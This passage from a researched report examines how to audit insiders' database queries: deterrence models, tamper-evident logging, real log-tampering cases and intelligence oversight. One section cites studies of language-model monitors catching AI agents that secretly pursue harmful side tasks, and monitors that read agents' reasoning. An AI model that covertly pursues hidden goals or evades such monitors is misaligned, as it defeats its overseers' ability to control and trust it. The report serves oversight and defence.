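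Automatically treating repeat accesses as explained is dangerous. Jiang and colleagues found that nearly all of repeat offenders' later violations involved the same patient as the first, so the first improper access would have excused the rest. A safer rule would accept a repeat access only if something else explained the first one.

The fake accesses also made the test too easy because the researchers paired users and patients at random, while real snoopers look up colleagues, relatives and neighbours. If a nurse snoops on a colleague who is being treated in her own department, the software might produce a plausible explanation for the access.

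Police could use the same method with the case numbers that Flock is making compulsory, and could also check whether the officer was working on the case. This would clear many routine searches without anyone reading a typed reason, but it would help little with patrol work or early enquiries, when officers may properly search before any case exists.

### Inspections that an insider cannot predict

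Insiders can adapt to what reviewers inspect. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which the auditor first sets the probability of inspecting each target and the severity of the punishment. The employee knows both and then chooses the violation with the best expected return, or none.

In a simplified model of deterrence, an employee gains g from an improper search if nobody catches it and loses L if somebody does. If the probability of being caught is p, the search is worth making only when (1 − p)g is greater than pL, so the auditor can deter it by raising p above g/(g + L). If L is nine times g, that threshold is 10%. To catch the search, a reviewer must both read it and recognise it as improper. A reviewer who recognises only 5% of improper searches therefore could not deter this employee even by reading every search.

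Harsher punishment lowers the threshold, but Blocki and colleagues also account for the harm it does to the organisation, because fearful employees get less done. Talk of "FISA jail" at the FBI suggests that this harm occurs in practice.

The model is also relevant to Flock's refusal to publish the criteria behind its alerts. In an audit game, the policy has to work even when employees know it. Random inspections meet this requirement because an officer who knows that one search in ten will be inspected still can't tell which one. Officers can evade a fixed threshold once they know it, for example by stopping at nine searches if the tenth sets off an alert. An agency could use both methods, publishing its rate of random inspection and keeping its thresholds secret.

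In their simulation with Vanderbilt's data, Yan and colleagues varied the order in which the auditor checked different kinds of alert. When the auditor could inspect just under a quarter of a typical day's alerts, their policy of randomizing the order deterred every simulated snooper. Always starting with the most serious kind did poorly, because the snoopers could predict it and choose victims whose records would set off a different kind of alert.

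These results depend on invented numbers for how much snoopers gain and lose. The standard model also needs complete information, which is hard to get in a real audit, as *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games* (2022) points out. It is also unclear whether a jealous officer weighs gains and losses at all, though Hanssen may have. He told his handlers that they overestimated the FBI's ability to stop him, and he was right about the logs, which nobody read.

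Warnings can help when auditors are able to inspect only a few requests. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), another study based on Vanderbilt's logs, simulated a system that sometimes responds to a suspicious request by warning the user that it may be investigated and asking whether to proceed. The auditor did better with warnings than with inspections alone, even after the researchers allowed for honest staff whom the warnings would scare off.

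Jiang and colleagues reported a hospital trial in which 219 of 444 staff received an email on the night of their improper access, telling them that the hospital had noticed. Only four of them (2%) did it again, compared with 40% of the staff who received no email. The researchers call the trial nonrandomised, although they say the hospital chose the recipients at random, and one of them worked for Protenus, which supplies monitoring software. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that reviewers should respond within hours where they can, since a prompt email may prevent repeated improper access that a quarterly audit would only detect afterwards.

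### Language models as log readers

A language model can compare the typed reason for every search in a log with the case file. It might flag, for example, an officer who gave "burglary" as the reason for looking up a car that appears nowhere in the burglary file. Justice Department lawyers did similar work by hand for the FBI, but few police forces could afford to do the same.

There is little good evidence on how well AI picks out improper queries. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists gaps in early research on hospital logs, including too little context in the logs and no validated measures of success. Tests on real audit logs are rare, according to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*.

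The closest evidence comes from tests of language models that monitor other AI systems. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov et al., 2025) tested whether models could spot records of AI agents secretly pursuing a harmful task alongside their assigned one. Given one harmful and one harmless record, the best monitor rated the harmful one as more suspicious 87% of the time. Newer models are probably better, but if 100 queries in a million were improper, a monitor at that level would produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Also in 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught much more misbehaviour when it could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The reasons people type for their queries might help an AI reviewer in the same way, though people can lie in them.

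An agency could plant improper queries to test an AI reviewer, as it could with Flock's software, but it would also have to measure false alarms, which takes a much larger test. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.01%, the agency would have to run about 30,000 proper queries through the reviewer and get no false alarms. Until it has done that, a language model is better suited to choosing which queries people should read than to clearing or accusing anyone.

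Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, uses language models to study conversations without showing them to analysts. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Analysts see only groups that include a minimum number of different users. Clio can reveal misuse that nobody had thought to look for, such as many accounts producing the same spam. It is much less useful for checking a minister or company head, because this minimum hides queries that only one person makes.

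### Why leaders are the hardest to check

Anomaly detection compares users with their peers or with their own past behaviour. A police force may have hundreds of patrol officers to compare with one another, but it has only one chief, who can plausibly take an interest in any case. If the chief has misused the system from the start, new misuse will look normal next to the old. A leader who asks different aides to run searches may leave no unusual pattern under anyone's name.

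Matching searches to cases doesn't solve this, because leaders rarely have cases of their own. At Michigan, the departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. This evidence is indirect because these staff were not leaders, but leaders' work is spread even more widely.

Hanssen had some of these advantages even as a middle-ranking supervisor. His headquarters rank gave him access to files that the FBI normally restricted to the field office running the case. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that he went six years without a performance evaluation in his last main posting, as liaison to a State Department office. No manager knew his work well enough to say which searches it required.

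Deterrence is also weaker if leaders can block their own punishment, because L falls towards zero and the threshold g/(g + L) rises towards 100%. Even near-certain detection might then fail to deter them, unless the reviewer can report to someone they do not control.

Because there are few leaders, reviewers can read all of their queries instead of sampling them or waiting for an alarm. If reviewers recognize 5% of the improper queries they read, they have a 64% chance of catching a leader who makes 20, but only a 5% chance of catching one who makes only one. Leaders therefore need to give more specific reasons for their queries than their staff do, although people may hesitate to ask them for any.

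Rules based on the target can help because they need no peer group. An alert on any search for a journalist, an election opponent or a leader's former spouse would work whether the leader or an aide typed the name. Vanderbilt introduced a similar rule in 2018 for the records of celebrities and public figures, which staff could open only after typing a justification. Hanssen's searches for the Clintons would have set off such an alert. Listing a leader's private enemies is harder than listing famous people, because the leader knows best who those enemies are.

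## How are logs protected from the people who run the system?

The log of Hanssen's searches survived, so investigators could read it once they suspected him, but an administrator may be able to keep such a record from surviving.

### Cases in which the log failed

In April 2016 Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the CIA unit that built hacking tools, copied the unit's archive and deleted hundreds of log files to hide what he had done. He then sent the archive to WikiLeaks. Managers had recently caught him restoring administrator rights they had revoked, and had moved those rights from the programmers to another division. But Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

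The CIA did not notice the theft of its hacking tools for almost a year, until WikiLeaks announced it in March 2017. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the network had no monitoring of users' activity and no robust auditing of its servers. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the agency might still not know. Yet the network met all the CIA's requirements at the time, because the agency let the owners of such systems decide how, or whether, to police themselves.

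In Greece, intruders tapped the mobile phones of the prime minister and about 100 other people on Vodafone's network, from around the time of the 2004 Olympics until March 2005. Their software used the network's built-in function for police wiretaps and kept its own activity out of the logs. It came to light only because an update to it stopped some text messages from arriving, which triggered an automatic failure report. Engineers from Ericsson, which made the telephone exchanges, then looked through routine snapshots of an exchange's memory and found the tapped numbers. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, an article from 2007, describe what investigators lacked when they tried to find the culprits:

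| Record | Why it was missing |
|---|---|
| Log of commands on the exchanges | Vodafone kept it for five days, because billing data needed the storage |
| Log of access to two of three management servers | An upgrade wiped it during the investigation, and Vodafone had kept no backup |
| Visitors' book at one exchange | Vodafone destroyed it when a six-month retention period ended |
| List of authorised taps to compare with actual taps | Vodafone had not bought the software that kept one |

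The Greek privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million, but in 2007 nobody had established who the intruders were.

Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025) contains a sworn declaration to Congress about a disputed 2025 case at the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles conflicts between employers and unions. Daniel Berulis, an IT specialist at the agency, said a manager passed on an instruction to keep no logs or records of the accounts created for staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. He said the accounts were to have the highest level of access, which would let their holders restrict or delete logs.

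Berulis wrote that he then found a large gap in the records and a monitoring tool switched off. He became suspicious because about 10 gigabytes of data seemed to have left the agency's case database, with a matching spike in outgoing network traffic. The cloud computing bill had also risen by 8% in a month, although it listed no new resources.

NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reported that internal documents supported this account and that 11 technical experts had reviewed it. The board's spokesman, Tim Bearese, told NPR that DOGE had not requested or received access and that an internal investigation had found no breach. Berulis's evidence for the instruction is second-hand, and he conceded that nobody could prove what data had left without the missing logs.

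The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, later examined DOGE's access to the board's systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. It found no evidence that the team had used them, according to the summary quoted in Lambert's *Department Of Government Efficiency*. GAO left the events of March to the board's inspector general, whose investigation was still open after GAO reported in April 2026, according to *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted*. GAO worked from the sign-in logs of the team members' accounts. That method would be much weaker for March, when staff allegedly created accounts without recording them.

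In Athens and at the labour board, the first signs of trouble came from records that nobody had designed to catch insiders, such as an error report and a bill. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made this point about the Greek case in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007). An insider who wants to leave no trace must know about all these records as well as the official log.

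### Chaining entries together

An outside copy of the whole log would expose any later change, but query logs are sensitive, and an agency may not want an outsider to hold them. The outsider can instead hold a hash of the log, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing the log changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", then

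hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

A log with three entries and an agreed starting value h₀ therefore has three fingerprints:

- h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

Suppose e₂ records that a police chief searched for his former wife, and an administrator changes it to a search for a stolen car, e₂′. The new entry no longer matches its fingerprint, h₂, so anyone who checks the log will notice the change. But the administrator can calculate new fingerprints, h₂′ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂′) and h₃′ = H(h₂′ ‖ e₃), and replace the old ones with them, after which the log passes every check. A computer would take seconds to recalculate the fingerprints for a million entries.

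Only an outsider who has kept the original fingerprint, h₃, can detect the change, because the altered log ends in h₃′. The outsider can store the fingerprint without seeing the log entries, and it is typically only 32 bytes long. But the outsider must receive it before the administrator changes the log. If the agency sends a fingerprint once a day, the administrator has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries.

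Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If the administrator removes e₃ and h₃, the remaining two entries still form a valid log. The outsider should therefore keep the number of entries along with the latest fingerprint, as *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) recommends. The paper describes software that screens gene-editing plans and keeps a hash-chained log. In the released version, one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. The paper concedes that the chain would then catch accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by the administrator. Buyers of a product with a hash-chained log should ask who besides the administrator holds the latest fingerprint.

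### Keys that the machine erases

Late in the 1990s two pairs of cryptographers, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, worked out how to protect old entries from someone who takes over the logging machine later. The method, now called forward-secure logging, works in its basic form like this:

1. An auditor chooses a secret key, k₁, keeps a copy and loads it into the machine.
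2. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to calculate a tag, tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, eᵢ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a fingerprint that nobody can produce without the key.
3. The machine calculates the next key, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and erases the old one.

An intruder who takes over just before the 1,000th entry finds k₁₀₀₀ and can forge every entry from then on. But the intruder can't reverse the hash function to recover k₉₉₉ or any earlier key, and so can't produce a valid tag for an altered old entry. The auditor, who still has k₁, can recalculate all the keys and check all the tags.

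Logs need separate protection against deletion. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that stored its tags unencrypted, so an intruder could delete the latest entries and pass off an older tag as the current one. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts its saved tags.

The method works better against some insiders than others. An employee who becomes an administrator in June cannot doctor the record of his searches in May. But Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker could not read the machine's secrets before taking it over, and an administrator who has run the machine since its first day may have copied the key k₁. To guard against that administrator, the agency still needs either an outsider who holds fingerprints of the log or hardware from which the administrator cannot extract keys.

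### Finding one entry among a million

To check one entry against the last fingerprint in a chain, a reviewer has to recalculate every later fingerprint, which is slow and requires seeing all the later entries, including other people's searches. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, computer scientists at Rice University, showed how an audit log can avoid this by using a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure.

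With four entries, the tree looks like this:

- **Entries:** a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄)
- **Pairs:** L = H(a ‖ b), M = H(c ‖ d)
- **Root:** R = H(L ‖ M)

Suppose a reviewer holds the root, R, and wants to know whether e₂ is in the log. The operator provides e₂ and two fingerprints, a and M. The reviewer calculates b from e₂, then L from a and b, then the root from L and M. If the result equals R, e₂ is in the log. This check is called an inclusion proof, and the reviewer can do it without seeing the other three entries.

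An inclusion proof needs only one more fingerprint each time the log doubles in size. For a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰), the proof takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose an outsider kept the root L from when the log held two entries. The log now has four entries and the root R. The operator supplies M, the combined fingerprint of the two new entries, and the outsider checks that H(L ‖ M) equals R. If it does, the first two entries are unchanged and in the same order. The proof is longer when the old log's size is not a power of two, but for a million entries it needs only about 20 fingerprints.

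### Showing different logs to different people

These proofs don't stop an operator from showing different logs to different readers, which engineers call a split view. A police force could show its own investigators a log that includes the chief's searches and show a court one that omits them. Each log would have its own root and pass every check, so neither the investigators nor the court would notice anything wrong.

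In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how well they could detect tampering with a log of AI agents' actions. A hash chain exposed 90% of the researchers' alterations and deletions, missing only those that affected the last entry. Adding a Merkle tree exposed the rest. Neither method exposed any of the split views they created at ten points in a log of 10,000 entries, but comparing the logs with roots stored outside the system exposed all ten.

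A witness is an outside party that keeps or countersigns these roots. It signs a new root only if the operator supplies a correct consistency proof from the last root it signed. Readers accept only countersigned roots, so the operator could not show a court and an investigator different logs without persuading the witness to sign two contradictory roots.

Using several witnesses makes it harder to get two conflicting versions of the log accepted. If there are n witnesses and readers require t signatures, any two accepted roots have at least 2t − n signers in common. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three would have to sign both versions. This protection assumes that the witnesses are independent. If all five work for the same minister, the minister could order them all to sign both.

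An operator can also withhold a new root while deciding what the log should contain, so the witness should expect roots at fixed times and report any that are late.

Bindschaedler and colleagues stored their roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. They estimated that recording the roots for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed whom to trust. The researchers accept that an ordinary public log or time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have chosen an outside auditor in advance. A police force that answers to a court or regulator can usually do this, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

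### Queries that never reach the log

A witness can show that nobody has changed a log's entries, but not that every query was logged. The FBI's contact filter, for example, left no record for a Merkle tree to protect. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system does not try to guarantee completeness. Engineers have three main ways to make unlogged queries harder, and each requires trust in something else.

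#### A gateway that logs before it answers

A gateway between users and the data can send each log entry to a machine that someone else controls, then wait for confirmation that the entry is safely stored before returning an answer. Users therefore can't get a result without leaving a record.

Beshane (2026) built part of such a gateway for AI systems and describes it in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*. The prototype records whether a request complies with a policy and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record has reached the disk. If the record cannot be written, the system stops. The prototype stores its logs only on its own disk, so its operator could still show different logs to different people or leave out records that no outsider has seen.

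The receipts could help in an audit of leaders, because an aide who runs a search on a minister's orders might want protection. If the log entry later disappears, the aide can produce the receipt and challenge the operator to find the matching record.

The gateway protects the log only if there is no other way to reach the data. Schulte took his copies from backups, which a gateway on the live system would not have recorded. The agency also has to trust the people who install and update the gateway's software. Because a failure of the log would stop every search, a police force would need an emergency procedure, which someone could abuse.

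#### Comparing the log with other records

Reconciliation means checking the log against something else that an unlogged query would affect. Vodafone could have matched each tap on the exchange's official list to a warrant, since every tap should have had one. But this would have found nothing, because the intruders' software kept its taps off the list. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest that analyzing call records might have worked, because whenever a tapped phone was in use, the exchange was also connecting a call to one of the intruders' phones. They add that the checks should run on a separate computer with its own software.

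Bills and network traffic are cruder evidence. If a database answers a million queries a day and its computing use varies by 1% for innocent reasons, an extra 10,000 queries could go unnoticed. A reviewer might notice someone copying a whole database, as Berulis believed he had noticed, but not a police chief looking up one person. Numbering every answer the database gives would be better, because a reviewer could look for a log entry for each one. But the reviewer would have to trust that the same administrator did not control both the numbering and the log.

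#### Hardware that reports what it is running

Some computer chips can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement containing the program's fingerprint. An outsider can compare this fingerprint with that of a published version of the gateway to check that the operator hasn't installed one that skips certain users. This is called remote attestation. If only the approved program can obtain the key that decrypts the data, the administrator can't simply bypass the gateway to read the database.

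Bindschaedler and colleagues propose attestation as future work and warn that an attacker might steal the chip's signing key or extract information in ways the chip does not prevent. The outsider also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation shows only that the approved program is running, and that program may itself be flawed. The FBI's contact filter was part of the bureau's own software, so an attested version of the system would have passed the check with the filter still in place.

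### How much the protection costs

Recent tests suggest that protecting a log of human queries takes little time. The table gives median times in milliseconds. The first two rows come from Bindschaedler and colleagues and the last two from Beshane.

| System | Time per event or request | Other measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log with no protection | 0.02 ms | 272 bytes per event |
| Hash chain, Merkle tree and outside roots | 0.05 ms | 512 bytes per event |
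| Signed record, not yet safely on disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 requests a second |
| Signed record, safely on disk before the answer | 16 ms | About 240 requests a second |

Waiting for the disk made Beshane's system more than 100 times slower, but users wouldn't notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. The system's capacity also looks sufficient. The University of Michigan's hospitals recorded 4.5 million accesses in the week that Fabbri and LeFevre studied, an average of about seven a second. Beshane's prototype, running on one Apple computer, could have handled roughly 30 times that rate. A year of the hospitals' accesses, at 512 bytes each, would fill about 120 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

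These are laboratory figures. Bindschaedler and colleagues mostly used artificial data, and the times in the table exclude sending each entry to another building and waiting for a reply. That might add between a few milliseconds and a tenth of a second, depending on distance.

Processing overhead is a bigger problem for logs of a computer's internal activity, such as every file that a program opens. These logs can reveal an administrator who bypasses the gateway, but a busy machine can produce entries faster than a protected log can store them. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, the logging system Nitro lost almost no entries, while other systems lost between 31% and 98% of theirs. Nitro also performed 10 to 25 times better in these tests, and two to ten times better in more realistic ones. An auditor can't tell a lost entry from one that an insider prevented, so if a system drops a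 third of its entries, an insider could blame a gap on overload.

### Separating the administrators

Cryptography limits what an administrator can do unnoticed, but an agency still has to decide who gets administrator rights. The basic rule is that the people who run a database should have no power over its log, and those who run the log should not be able to search the database. An administrator then needs help from someone on another team to run a secret search.

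The CIA tried such a separation when it took administrator rights away from Schulte and the other programmers, but it left his open session running. An agency that withdraws someone's rights has to end their live sessions and change any passwords they know. The task force found that users of the CIA network had shared administrator passwords, so even an intact log might not have identified the person behind an action.

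Speed matters most when an employer dismisses an administrator. In 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib Akhter of conspiracy to commit computer fraud over the deletion of about 96 US government databases. According to CyberInsider, prosecutors said he and his twin brother used their privileged access after a federal contractor fired them both. A witness could have shown that records were missing after such an attack, but restoring them would have required a separate copy.

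Administrator rights can also be temporary. Berulis said that labour board staff normally had to give a reason and get approval each time they wanted powerful access. The highest role he could request lasted an hour at most. The board also had accounts for auditors, who could read what they needed but change nothing. According to his declaration, staff suggested giving DOGE these accounts, but this "was not open to discussion".

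Under a two-person rule, nobody can perform a dangerous action alone. Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a systems administrator, took a huge number of NSA documents in 2013. The agency's director then said it would introduce a two-person rule for its administrators. For logs, the obvious actions to cover are deleting entries, switching off recording and changing where the copies go.

If one administrator in 100 would agree to falsify a log, and each decides independently, the chance that two chosen at random would both agree is 1 in 10,000. But a leader who commands both can give them the same order, which makes their decisions far from independent. The alleged instruction at the labour board came from above the people who kept the records. Berulis also wrote that his colleagues were ready to report the incident to the government's cybersecurity agency when they were ordered to drop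 the matter.

### How long to keep the log

Investigators can use a log only if it still exists when they become suspicious. Vodafone kept its log for only five days, so it was useless for investigating an intrusion that lasted about seven months. The CIA took almost a year to learn of Schulte's theft, and the NSA took about seven years to discover one of the 12 cases its inspector general listed. A retention period of a few months would be too short for many important cases.

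Keeping logs for a long time puts privacy at risk, because a log of searches shows whom the police or an intelligence agency was interested in. Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce this risk by encrypting each entry's contents with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 receives only the keys for those three. When the retention period ends, the agency can destroy the keys, which makes the contents unreadable without breaking the chain of fingerprints. A witness can keep the fingerprints indefinitely, since one a day takes up less than 12 kilobytes a year, but can't use them to reconstruct a log that the agency has destroyed.

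Any retention rule also needs an exception for investigations. Vodafone's upgrade wiped the access logs four months after the company found the intruders' software, and the company destroyed the visitors' book on schedule while investigators were still at work. Investigators should send the order to stop deleting directly to whoever holds the outside copy, since the organisation under investigation may be slow to pass it on.

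## How can queries be audited when they are state secrets?

A log of an intelligence agency's searches can be more sensitive than the data searched. An archive of intercepted messages covers a huge number of people, most of little interest, but the log shows whom the agency is looking at now. A foreign official who found his number in the log would change phones. If the search term was a nickname that only one friend used, he could also work out who had informed on him. Repeated searches for one building might reveal a planned raid.

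Every reviewer who can read the log might leak it. Hanssen had permission to see secrets, and he used the FBI's records to check whom it suspected. An agency may therefore resist a large audit because it fears leaks, even if it has no misconduct to hide.

But most of the ways police misuse came to light do not work when queries are secret. Marci Bakely found the Braselton police chief's searches on a public website, and reporters found others through records requests. If an analyst reads an American's intercepted messages for a bad reason, that person will probably never know. Governments therefore depend on cleared reviewers, who are legally authorized to see classified information.

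### Who can open the log?

Reviewers who can search an agency's systems themselves don't have to reveal what they suspect or rely on the agency for a complete answer, as they would if they had to request records.

| Country | Reviewer | How it sees queries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FISA Court | Relies on what the Justice Department reports |
| United States | Intelligence committees in Congress | Ask the agencies and read the Justice Department's reports |
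| Norway | EOS Committee | Searches the agencies' systems itself, with exceptions |
| Netherlands | CTIVD | Searches the agencies' systems itself |
| United Kingdom | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Sends inspectors, who can demand access to systems |
| Germany | Independent Control Council | Inspects the foreign intelligence service, for technical surveillance only |

Norway's parliament appoints the seven members of the EOS Committee, and sitting members of parliament cannot serve on it. Its staff search the agencies' computers before an inspection, so the agencies do not choose what the committee sees. The main exception is what the foreign intelligence service calls "particularly sensitive information", which includes the identities of human sources and some risky operations abroad. The exception protects the secrets that would do most harm if leaked, but an improper search would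 also be easiest to hide among them.

The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence agencies between two bodies. The TIB checks a minister's permission for the most intrusive operations and can block them. The CTIVD reviews what the agencies did. Since 2024 it has also been able to order an agency to stop some cyber operations, and the agency's minister can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

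In Britain, senior judges working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner approve the most intrusive warrants, and the commissioner's inspectors later check samples of how agencies used them. These inspections are of limited use if nobody tells the inspectors which part of a system to look at. They did not uncover a serious problem at MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, which for years kept data in ways that broke its legal safeguards. MI5 told the commissioner about the problem in 2019, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the agency had acted unlawfully since late 2014.

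The FISA Court has no inspectors of its own. It can appoint outside lawyers, as it did for its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), but they too work largely from what the government submits. In 2024 Congress gave certain members and their staff the right to attend the court's hearings. The Justice Department then banned them from taking notes or telling other members what they had heard, claimed the power to remove them from parts of a hearing, and said it had room for only four at a time. Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected that everyone attending already had clearance, so protecting secrets could not justify these limits.

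### Germany and the third party rule

Much of what an intelligence agency holds comes from foreign partners. Under a convention called the third party rule, an agency may not pass on a partner's material without the partner's consent. If a reviewer counts as a third party, the partner can veto an audit.

The NSA gave Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, search terms to run on communications it intercepted. In 2015 a parliamentary inquiry asked to see about 40,000 search terms that the BND had rejected, many of them aimed at European targets. The government refused because the United States had not consented. Instead, it let a retired judge, Kurt Graulich, read the list and report on it. The Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016.

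Four years later the court ruled on a complaint by Reporters Without Borders and others about the BND's surveillance of foreigners. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) requires reviewers who can randomly check the entire surveillance process on their own initiative. They must have their own budget and control over their staff, and the third party rule must not obstruct them. The court reasoned that the rule comes from agreements between governments, which Germany can negotiate differently. A reviewer who belongs to the receiving state and keeps the same secrets can count as part of the recipient rather than as a third party. A partner might still respond by sharing less, but it already accepts that the BND's own staff and lawyers will read its material.

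Germany set up the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022. Its judges approve surveillance orders in advance, and a separate unit checks how the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, carries them out. However, *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf*, a paper from the Berlin think tank interface, points out that the council covers only the BND's technical work, meaning bulk interception abroad and the hacking of foreigners' devices there.

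When oversight is divided in this way, an agency can refuse one reviewer by saying that only another may check. The federal data protection commissioner asked to see the orders behind a BND file on hacking operations, and the BND replied that only the council could check them. In 2026 a court ruled that the commissioner could not sue for access, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*. She can complain to the Chancellery, which supervises the BND and had already rejected her office's objection. A draft law from 2026 would widen the council's remit, but the German section of Reporters Without Borders considers the council too poorly equipped for the extra work.

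### The FISA Court's secret ruling on search filters

On 17 March 2026 the FISA Court approved another year of Section 702 surveillance but objected to filters that analysts use to narrow their results. A similar filter at the FBI had run an unknown number of unlogged searches until early 2025.

The government has confirmed only an outline of the problem. In unclassified talking points quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), it said that the agencies' approach to certain "technical capabilities" "could present deficiencies". The government had until 16 April to appeal or correct the problem.

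The details come from press reports. In April the New York Times reported that the court had ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters. The judge reportedly decided that narrowing a foreign target's results to one American counts as a U.S. person query and must follow the stricter rules. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this, though an anonymous source told it that the judge's concerns covered the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the Times, also names the CIA.

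Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), drawing on the Times and the Washington Post, describes the FBI's newer filter as similar to the one it had switched off, and says the Justice Department seems to have approved the newer filter's use. It is unclear how this filter relates to the rebuilt version of the old one. If the reports are right, the published 2025 counts of U.S. person queries are too low for the NSA and CIA as well as the FBI, and auditors who checked every labelled query would have missed these searches for the second time in two years. Agency fact sheets from March 2026 put the FBI's compliance at 98.9% and do not mention the court's findings, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

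Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that Congress should define a query as any search made to find or read an American's information, wherever it is stored and however the software retrieves it. This definition would help auditors more than another layer of approvals, though programmers could still misapply it when they add new features.

#### What senators could say about it

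The Justice Department gave the court's opinion to Congress in April, so cleared senators could read it. Ron Wyden told the Senate that the court had found "serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights", but he could not describe them. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, accused him of distorting classified material and warned that "there are going to be some consequences", according to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026). The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in debate, but the Senate can still punish its own members. Voters could not read the opinion to check either senator's account.

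Wyden's only leverage was that the Senate needed his consent to pass a 45-day extension of Section 702 quickly. In return for his consent, he obtained a letter from Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, quotes the letter, in which they told the administration that they expected it to publish the opinion within 15 days. *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, also from his office, records that the date passed without a release. In June Wyden left a classified letter about the findings in a secure office where other senators could read it before they voted.

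The law sets a 180-day deadline for declassifying significant opinions. In July Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, answered "Yes" when senators asked in writing whether he would meet it. Jay Clayton, now the Director of National Intelligence, said only that the government was "working arduously". The deadline passed on 13 September with the opinion still secret (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). In October Wyden and another Democrat, Adam Schiff, demanded by 6 November an explanation and the names of the officials responsible.

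#### The lawsuit and the case for secrecy

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 October. The intelligence director's office agreed to expedite the request and then stopped answering emails, according to the complaint described in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). EPIC sued in a federal court in Washington on 24 November.

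The government has arguments for delay. A description of the filters might show foreign targets how analysts find them. An anonymous source in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) said the Justice Department was appealing the ruling, and the department may not want to publish a decision that a higher court could overturn.

The release of the previous year's opinion makes these arguments look weak. ODNI, the intelligence director's office, consulted the agencies about what to black out and approved a redacted version for release 178 days after the court issued the opinion, two days before the deadline. That version described the FBI's earlier filter, including the drop-down menu. The law also lets the government publish an unclassified summary when national security prevents it from releasing the opinion itself. Laperruque (2026) argues in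 *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that withholding the newer opinion breaks the law. The administration has not publicly explained why a redacted text or a summary would be impossible.

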